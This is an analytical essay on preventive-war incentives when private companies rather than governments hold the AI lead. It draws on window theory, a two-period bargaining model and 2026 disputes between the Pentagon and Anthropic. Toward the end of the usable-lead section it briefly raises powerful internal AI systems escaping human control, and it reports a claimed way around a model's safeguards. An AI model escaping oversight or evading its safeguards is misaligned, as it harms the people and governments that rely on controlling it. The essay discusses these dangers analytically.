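# Preventive war incentives when private companies, not governments, hold the lead in AI

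## Window theory and its assumption that governments hold the power

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from growing stronger later, when that rival is not about to attack. Window theory, a theory in international relations, tries to explain when governments launch such attacks. According to the theory, governments are most tempted when power is shifting against their state and they will soon lose the chance to stop the shift.

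A few scholars have recently asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could produce such a shift in power, especially between the United States and China. Most of them write as though each government controlled its country's AI systems. But private companies build and run the leading systems, and a company can refuse, delay or bargain in ways that an army normally cannot. Whether window theory still applies depends on how that difference affects a rival's fears.

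### Windows and the wars they may cause

In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sets out window theory at length, arguing that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. Such a fluctuation is a "window", and there are two kinds. A window of opportunity is a temporary period when a state can act with better prospects than it will have later. A window of vulnerability is a coming period when a state expects to be weaker against a rival than it is now. A single shift in power can open both for a state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness. Windows can last for years when one economy grows faster than another, or for weeks when one army mobilizes before its opponent or an ally is briefly willing to help.

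Attack is the most direct result of a closing window, but a declining state also takes bigger risks in diplomacy, since a war it does not want looks less bad when its prospects are getting worse anyway. It hurries negotiations and distrusts any agreement that the other side could break once it is stronger. Rising states want to keep the peace until the shift in power is complete, but Van Evera thinks this only partly offsets the danger.

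Preventive attack is often confused with preemptive attack. A preemptive attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and that moving first brings an advantage. This incentive affects both sides at once, while the preventive incentive affects only the side in decline. Van Evera points out that better warning systems reduce the risk of preemption but do nothing about a shift in power.

*Preventive War* (Levy, 2011) summarizes the preventive motive as "better now than later". The main issue is power, and the particular quarrel between the two states is secondary. Levy's conditions for a strong motive recur throughout the work on AI. The motive is stronger when the shift in power is large, permanent or fast, since a fast shift leaves the declining state less time to find allies or rearm. Even a limited shift can provoke an attack if it takes the rival across a military threshold, most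 clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons. The declining state must also expect the rival to exploit its new strength. The attack has to work, too, and if the rival could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk.

Many declining states have not started preventive wars. Richard Ned Lebow titled a 1984 article *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?*, and Levy's survey gives reasons for doubt. Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting the bomb. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. Van Evera attributes the danger largely to mistaken perceptions, describing windows in a teaching handout, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, as "common in perception, rare in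 reality". If that is right, a government's beliefs about a rival's future strength matter more than the strength itself.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows why window theory is appealing and why it is hard to prove in a given case. In *Putin's Preventive War* (2024/25), Posen argues that Vladimir Putin feared a permanent shift in the balance of power if Ukraine joined NATO. He argues that American and NATO training, arms and advice to Ukraine probably convinced Putin that there was little time left to prevent it at a reasonable cost. Posen cites Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, who similarly explained that Putin expected the military option only to get harder with time. Goldgeier and Taylor (2025) reject this reading and argue that the invasion was an imperial war meant to bring Ukraine under Russian control. They and Posen continued the argument in published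 letters (2026).

The evidence on motive is inconclusive, and Posen accepts that historians will go on debating whether strategy, ideology or a mixture explains the decision to invade. Posen assumes the theory is valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts, so the article can show that the invasion fits the logic of prevention but cannot test that logic.

### Why the rising state cannot simply promise

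War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon gave the standard explanation for why a rising state might not offer one in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength, because no higher authority will hold it to its word. Scholars call this the commitment problem. Robert Powell extended the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and traced several routes to war back to large, rapid shifts in power.

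In an example with invented numbers, two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the whole stake in both periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, whichever period they fight in.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it today is the entire stake, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising state is stronger and makes the offer, so it need offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Peace therefore yields at most 1 in total, and the declining state attacks.

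| | Declining state | Rising state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Peace, with the rising state using its strength later | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Peace, with the rising state giving up 0.6 later | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Both states would prefer the bargain in the last row to war, and the rising state would sign it today. But when the second period arrives, the rising state can keep the whole stake without a fight, and the declining state knows this in advance. *Preventive War*, from the teaching site Game Theory 101, explains that the two sides would reach a settlement once the shift was over. The declining state attacks because that peace would be bad for it, even if it expects no later war.

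The result depends on some of the example's assumptions more than others. The example has the stronger side make the later offer. If the declining state made it instead, that state would get 0.2 in the second period, and peace would still be worth only 1.2. The example also has no discounting, so the second period counts as much as the first. A government would keep the peace if it valued the second period at less than 0.375 of the first, if its chance of winning fell no lower than 0.6, or if war cost more than 0.6.

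Peace would also be the better choice if victory secured only today's stake because the rival recovered in time for the second period. Attacking would then yield only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The commitment problem therefore leads to war only when the shift in power is large, the attacker's losses are small enough, and the effects of the attack last.

### The theory applied to AI

In window theory, AI could cause an unusually large and fast shift in power. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. If such systems could improve their own successors, a modest lead might widen quickly. At the extreme, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. In the two-period example, that would reduce the rival's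 later chance of winning to nearly zero.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the resulting commitment problem, asking whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive strategic advantage over its adversaries. Such a promise looks hard to make, though perhaps feasible, if adversaries are confident that the United States will gain the advantage and would use it against them. The prospects are better if adversaries are uncertain on those points, which the paper treats as the more realistic assumption, because partial reassurance might keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

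The most direct study of the risk is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from the American research organization RAND. Using three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

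The second finding is surprising because the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. A plausible explanation is that the leader by then knows what the technology can do and may have better means of attack, while the state that is behind must risk war over a capability that does not yet exist. The leader also has a window of opportunity, because its monopoly ends when the rival catches up.

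Their framework resembles Levy's. Its four variables, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, are the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available forms of attack, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival appears. Preventive war is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Slow adoption by armies and industries reduces the pressure to attack, since a state that is behind can still hope to catch up.

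Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also see reasons both for and against expecting a preventive attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

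Nuclear weapons are also the basis of the strongest case against the whole scenario, which Fearon makes in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a state with a secure nuclear force is dangerous to invade however far behind it falls in other respects. North Korea has a tiny economy and is still safe from conquest by much richer enemies. An AI lead would change this only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

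Fearon doubts that either a disarming strike or a missile defence would be reliable. A strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could keep adding decoys. A cyberattack might disable the enemy's command system for a while, but governments can isolate such systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in or carried by underwater drones.

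If Fearon is right, the two-period example overstates the danger in both periods, because a nuclear-armed state's ability to protect what it values most would not collapse in the second, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival in the first could cost far more than 0.6. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a compatible conclusion about conventional war, arguing that modern militaries adapt to one another in ways that would keep even a perfect intelligence from winning easily.

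The argument has limits, some of which Fearon concedes. AI could still help a state seize territory that its opponent does not regard as vital. For instance, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent may also take dangerous steps to protect it. Rendall and colleagues add that a capability that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable.

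The most serious reply to Fearon comes from Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, who argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, regardless of what it can really do. This substantially qualifies Fearon's argument, given Van Evera's finding that states often imagine windows that do not exist. Fearon offers good reasons why a government should not panic about a rival's lead in AI, but it is much less certain that leaders in a crisis would accept them.

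### One actor that gains the power and decides on war

These writers disagree about how much power AI will bring, but nearly all of them assume that a state will hold it. Levy defines preventive war as a state's strategy for responding to a shift in power between two states. In the two-period example, a single "rising state" acquires the new strength, makes the later offer and decides whether to fight. The assumption did little harm in the cases from which scholars developed the theory. Levy's examples of sudden increases in strength that gave a neighbour reason to attack are a strategic railway, a programme of army reform, a purchase of arms and a nuclear programme. In each case, the government that stood to gain the strength would also decide how to use it.

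Window theory accounts for private wealth, since differences in economic growth can open a window. But governments usually turn wealth into military power slowly, through taxes and procurement, and a rival can watch them do it. An AI company's lead is different because the company has the capability, and much of the skill needed to use it, from the start.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, is unusually open about this simplification. It treats the United States as a single decision-maker but acknowledges that many independent private companies there make key decisions about AI, and that the same is somewhat true of China. It argues that the simplification is reasonable in some cases because Washington would probably take a more active role if China began to sabotage American AI projects.

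That defence covers what happens after an attack. A rival government deciding whether to attack must first estimate what the home government (that of the country where the leading company is based) could do with the lead if left alone. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in the example assumes that the home government could use the whole lead. The usable lead, q, is the part it could turn to its own ends in time to matter, and a rival may misjudge q as easily as it misjudges the technology. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies raises a related difficulty, because a home government that went to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI might be defending something that belonged to a company.

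In late 2026, the most capable models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models also come from companies and are some months behind. The leading developers have stronger models that they have not released, so a foreign government judging the size of the American lead has to estimate both what these companies have and what Washington could do with it.

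## A country's AI lead and the part its government can use

The usable lead, q, is the share of a country's AI lead that its government can use in time to matter, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It differs from national capability, legal ownership and military adoption.

National capability is what a country's companies, universities and laboratories can together do with AI, and it sets the upper limit on what the government can use. Legal ownership is a poor measure of how much of that capability is available to the government. A government that owns no AI company may get most of what it wants by contract, while one that seizes a company may lose its engineers.

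Military adoption, the extent to which armed forces use AI in their work, can grow even if the usable lead does not. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of Pentagon staff using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43 per cent of the workforce. Officials were especially pleased with how quickly the tools drafted reports for Congress. A rival whose models are some months behind can also automate paperwork, so doing so hardly counts as using a lead.

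### Wealth that a government could not use

The idea that governments can draw on only part of their countries' strength is older than AI. In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria asks why the United States did so little abroad in the decades after its Civil War. By 1885 it was the richest country in the world. Yet around 1890 its army ranked fourteenth, behind Bulgaria's, and its navy was weaker than Italy's, as David Gordon recounts in *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (The Mises Review, 1998).

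Zakaria argues that leaders make foreign policy, and that they can use "only that fraction of national power that the state apparatus can extract". He calls this state-centred realism, and it differs from the classical realist view that nations expand when they have the power to do so. For about 25 years after 1865, the fraction American leaders could use was small. Presidents and the Senate fought over foreign policy, and state and local governments collected much more revenue than Washington did. William Seward, the secretary of state, wanted Cuba but gave up when Congress resisted. By the 1890s, a stronger presidency and a more professional civil service had given leaders access to more of the country's wealth. The United States took only 6 of the 22 chances to expand that Zakaria identifies between 1865 and 1889, but 25 of the 32 between 1889 and 1908.

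Reviewers found weaknesses in this evidence. Gordon objects that Zakaria counts decisions both to expand and not to expand as support for the theory, so it could hardly fail the test. Amr Sabet, reviewing *From Wealth to Power*, argues that economic growth helped to create the stronger state, so the two causes are hard to separate. The Foundation for Economic Education's review of the book (1999) notes that President James K. Polk expanded the country vigorously in the 1840s with an even weaker government.

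These objections weaken Zakaria's explanation of American expansion more than they weaken the distinction between a nation's power and its government's, which all three reviewers accept. But Polk's example shows the risk of estimating q from institutions alone, since a determined leader can do a lot with a weak state.

Jeffrey Taliaferro generalized the distinction. His *State building for future wars* (2006) defines state power as a state's relative ability to extract and mobilize resources from its society, and attributes it to institutions, nationalism and ideology. *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (2012) opens with China and Japan, which both faced Western imperialism in the mid-nineteenth century. China's Qing dynasty could not mobilize enough resources to defend its empire, while Japan's new leaders spent twenty years methodically copying the European powers.

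*State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing* (Borges, Smith and Eslami, 2025) explains that, in Taliaferro's account, a state can take resources by coercion or obtain them by contract. The coercive methods are taxation, requisition and expropriation. They work well for money and equipment, but less well for the skill of people who can resign.

Even a government that has the resources may not know how to fight with them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread and effect of a military innovation depend on how much money it takes and how much an organization must change to adopt it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he applies this theory to AI and cites the aircraft carrier as a precedent. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to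 battleships that at first it used the carrier's aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare.

These three scholars explain why some governments get less out of their countries' wealth or inventions than others do. None of them was calculating when a rival should attack, so it is an inference from their work that a rival that reasons carefully should fear the part of a country's AI lead that its government can use. That part may be much smaller than the whole lead.

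### From a company's breakthrough to a government's use of it

Suppose an American company builds an AI system far better than any built abroad. The US government would have to complete five steps before it could use the system against another state. The table gives each step an invented chance of success, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
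|---|---|---|
| Learning that the breakthrough exists | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Getting access to it | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Having legal authority to use it as intended | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Keeping the staff's cooperation | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Putting it to work in time | 0.5 | 0.20 |

None of the five chances is below one half, yet together they give a q of only about 0.20.

Before a government can use a company's most advanced model, it has to learn that the model exists. Companies use new models internally, sometimes for a long time, before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that they may have strong reasons never to release their most advanced systems. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), information about internal use comes out only when companies choose to disclose it.

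The chance is still high, at 0.9, because a breakthrough is hard to keep secret. More than two dozen sources contributed to an Axios report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A government can learn from such a report that powerful models exist, but perhaps not what they could do for its armed forces.

The Pentagon has made AI companies' products easier to obtain. A January 2026 memorandum requires suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In May the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks. But the 30-day rule applies only once a model is public, so it does not cover models that a company keeps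 to itself.

A government may have an AI model but lack the legal authority to use it as it wants, for example to break into a foreign network. Its contract with the company may exclude that use, and the US government has already argued with AI companies over such limits.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a national security memorandum signed in June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This protects systems already in military use but does not by itself entitle the government to a model that a company has never supplied.

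**Keeping the staff's cooperation.** Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that AI engineers were scarce and that companies could pay them more than the armed forces could, so militaries might have to depend on civilian firms. At the time, some developers, including DeepMind, refused to work with militaries at all, but DeepMind's parent company, Google, was among those that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026. The June memorandum also sets up a reserve of outside experts for the government to call on. However, engineers who accept routine military work might still resign over an attack on another country, and the outside experts would need time to learn an unfamiliar system.

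**Putting the AI to work in time** is probably the hardest step. Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that engineering, production and training nearly always delay the military use of a new idea. Mueller assumes in the same volume that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. If rivals are only months behind, they could catch up long before then. Horowitz adds that technology with commercial uses generally spreads faster than purely military technology, so a company's lead may be especially short.

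The Pentagon's experience suggests that AI adoption is slow in some respects. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, has complained that too much of its data is "stranded" in separate systems where operators and engineers cannot see it, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the armed services 30 days to list their data. Rogelberg cites Brookings Institution research that attributes slow adoption across the federal government to a shortage of capable staff, a risk-averse culture and problems with procurement and funding.

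However, some uses of AI might need very little reorganization. Horowitz contrasts carriers with nuclear weapons, which are expensive to acquire but require little change from the organization that adopts them, and which give their owner enormous power even in crude form. Governments may need years to master the most valuable military use of AI if it resembles carrier warfare, but if it resembles nuclear weapons, a small team might be enough, for instance to direct a devastating cyberattack. Nobody knows which comparison is better, so the figure of 0.5 is little more than a guess.

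### How much of the lead makes an attack worthwhile

In the two-period example, a home government that can use only a share q of the lead reduces its rival's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.7q, and not all the way to 0.1. Its later offer must therefore be worth at least 0.8 − 0.7q − 0.1 to the rival. If the rival also receives the whole of today's stake, peace is worth

1 + (0.8 − 0.7q − 0.1) = 1.7 − 0.7q.

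An attack is still worth 1.5 to the rival, so attacking is better than waiting only if q is greater than 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. When q is 0.20, peace is worth about 1.56, and the rival does better by waiting. The result is the same whether the home government is certain to get a fifth of the lead or has a one-in-five chance of getting all of it, because the example counts only average outcomes.

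These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the five chances. Small changes would reverse the result, since raising each chance by about 7 per cent would bring q to the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the rival's present chance of winning a war. If that chance were 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the whole lead would still reduce it to 0.1, the rival would gain by attacking only if q exceeded 0.5. The cost of war does not affect the threshold as long as it stays below 0.6, because a higher cost makes attacking less attractive but also lowers what the rival could demand later by threatening to fight.

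A rival may think q is low. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI built by an American company, and might even be content to let the Americans get there first, expecting China to put the technology to better use. Leaders who thought this way would have less reason to attack than the size of the American lead alone would suggest.

### Why a rival might still fear the whole lead

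A crisis could raise all five chances. Within weeks, a government that feared for its country's survival might demand to see what companies had built, override their contracts, appeal to engineers' patriotism and suspend its own procurement rules. If the chances rose to 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, q would be about 0.54 and peace would be worth only 1.32 to the rival. Even if the rival thought the probability of such a crisis was one in four, its average estimate of q would be about 0.29.

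*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), a forum post whose author disclaims expertise in government and law, gives some reasons to expect governments to control AGI. Officials could begin by informally asking each leading company for updates, with an implied threat of legal action. The author thinks a company could escape a fully motivated government only if its AI advanced very quickly.

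The historical evidence is better. Sabet notes that the American state Zakaria calls weak had just fought the Civil War, which proved that it could extract resources when it had to. Borges and colleagues argue that a state may leave its capacity unused until a "seismic event" makes its leaders reconsider their military needs. They say the 2008 war with Georgia was such an event for Russia and persuaded its leaders to modernize their forces.

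The war in Georgia gave Russia's leaders a reason to modernize, but they still needed years to buy new weapons and test them in smaller conflicts. This suggests that a crisis may raise the chances of the first four steps more than the fifth. Even if the fifth chance stayed at 0.5 while the other four rose as above, q would reach about 0.39. The obstacles between a company and its government are therefore weak protection in a crisis, which is also when a rival is most likely to consider an attack.

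The long history of private arms manufacture raises a different doubt. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that Washington could buy strategic capabilities from AI companies that remained independent, just as defence contractors already make many American military systems. The Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

Private ownership does not by itself weaken a state, and the five steps help explain why. When a government orders a fighter aircraft, it knows what the manufacturer is building because it wrote the requirements. It takes delivery of the finished aircraft, and its own pilots fly it in an air force that already knows how to use fighters. If each of the five chances were 0.95, q would be about 0.77.

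A leading AI company, by contrast, develops its models largely for civilian customers and can keep the best ones on its own computers. These differences lower q, but they could disappear. The more the Pentagon's relationship with AI companies resembles its relationship with arms makers, the less a rival can rely on them.

Armed forces may not use a technology even when it comes from a familiar supplier. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers autonomously. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, was easier to adopt because it did not threaten the status of any important group of officers. A government may therefore readily buy AI for existing tasks but be slow to make the larger changes that would shift the balance of power.

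The lead might also harm a rival even if the home government never uses it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the concern that power could concentrate inside AI companies, or that insiders could misuse powerful internal systems without outside oversight. These systems might also be under nobody's control. The sources in Mills's report believe the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast.

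In these cases q understates the danger. Let r be the chance that, if the home government could not use the lead, a company or an uncontrolled system with that lead would harm the rival just as badly. The total danger is then q + (1 − q)r. If q is 0.20, the total reaches the threshold when r is about 0.11.

But this sum counts very different dangers as the same. A company could replace the rising state in the example only if it could impose its terms on a foreign government, which would take far more than a good AI model. If it could, the commitment problem might be worse than with a rising state, because a promise from the home government would not bind the company.

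An uncontrolled system would threaten the home government as well as its rival. Neither state would gain the strength that the other lost, and both would have reason to shut the system down. The rival might still use force if the home government refused to act, but it would do so to remove a shared danger rather than from the fear of decline that window theory describes.

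## How far Washington and Beijing can direct their AI companies

A government can direct an AI company it does not own through laws, contracts, licences or informal pressure. How much a rival should fear this control depends on what it can achieve. By blocking the release of a model, a government can keep the model from customers, including foreign ones, but this does not help its own armed forces. To use the company's lead against another state, the government needs either the company's agreement or the power to make it build or deploy what officials ask for.

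In 2026 the US government stopped one company's release and limited another's. It also gained the use of a very capable model by agreement. But in that year's main disputes, it never made a company supply AI for a purpose the company had refused. Beijing has more control over its companies, but their models are still behind the American ones, so it has no lead to use yet.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

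American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the Pentagon was allowed to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of preventing a forbidden use.

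In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

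Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

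The two sides disagree about what Anthropic wanted. Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify that operation as the January mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

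Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Anthropic defends its limits by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give the dates of the early rulings.

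| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, California | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Blocked the designation for the time being |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Supply chain security act of 2018 | Left the designation in force during the case |
| August 27 | District court, California | Section 3252 | Struck down the designation |
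| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Supply chain security act of 2018 | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an adversary, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon was running it. Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

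The majority in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly, as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion but not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

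Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Under the rulings, the government can stop buying from a company and, for now, exclude it from defence work. Neither power lets it force the company to supply what it has refused, but a severe enough penalty could have the same effect. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing.

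Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that if it supplies essential AI and keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure the AI will work when they need it.

So far the penalty has not made Anthropic drop its two limits, though the company says it lost billions of dollars in business. Its competitors were more willing, and by May the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot. The Pentagon still had to bargain, and it accepted some safety clauses that OpenAI added to its agreement after a public backlash.

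The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and tolerate the loss because it had other suppliers. A government that switches from the best company to the next best loses only the gap between them. If the leading American company were six months ahead of every foreign rival and the second were four months ahead, Washington would keep two-thirds of its lead after switching. It would keep much less if one company were far ahead of all the others, which is also when a rival state would have the most to fear.

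Switching also takes time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other models on September 11. The Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems, including one run by the software company Palantir for sorting and analysing intelligence. The change therefore took about seven months from the March designation. If an AI lead lasts only a few months, a dispute of this kind could take up all of that time.

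Courts might interfere less in wartime. When the Washington court left the designation in force in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

### Mythos and the National Security Agency

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about uses of AI that matter less to foreign governments than the size of the dispute suggests. Surveillance of Americans does not threaten another state, and the Pentagon can look for autonomous weapons elsewhere. A rival has more reason to fear an attack on its computer networks, and Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations before the dispute became public.

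On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access to only about 40 organizations, arguing that a wider release would be too dangerous. Before any outsider used the model, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies.

By April 16 the White House was discussing how the federal government could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources saying that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, was already using it. The NSA's purpose was unclear, but most other organizations with access were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems.

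Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays more detail from an early June Financial Times report. The newspaper's sources said the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help adapt it. The sources expected Mythos to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

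These accounts rest on anonymous sources. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment on the April report, and the NSA did not respond. But Judge Lin's ruling supports part of the story. It describes continuing talks between Anthropic and several agencies about how best to use Mythos, and cites news reports that the NSA had begun to deploy it.

If the accounts are right, the government was using a leading model offensively about two months after the model was announced. It did this without forcing the company that made the model to do anything, and while trying to exclude that company from defence work.

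The episode showed that Washington can quickly use a company's lead when the company is willing and the task needs little reorganization. It is not evidence that Washington could have got Mythos if Anthropic had objected. Anthropic decided which organizations would have access, and it could decide differently about its next model. It is also unclear whether the NSA kept Mythos after the Pentagon stopped using Claude in October.

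### Holding back a release

In June Trump issued Executive Order 14409, under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the order rejects any licensing system, and officials test the models against classified benchmarks under a promise of confidentiality. The Pentagon has a separate 30-day rule for its suppliers.

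The executive order does not authorize the government to block a release or demand a model. It mainly helps officials learn what a company has built, and only if the company plans to release it. In practice, the government may expect more. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now think they must offer early access and consult officials throughout a major launch.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework that governs it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether a company could also share them with foreign governments.

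The government had already shown that it could compel an AI company to act. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until July 1. One of the two was Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public. Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, and an online model can have users in many countries.

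Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards but had given no evidence or details. The company maintained the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud computing business had warned officials about the problem. The full details remain classified or disputed, and the Cairo Review could not establish which officials had the authority to decide.

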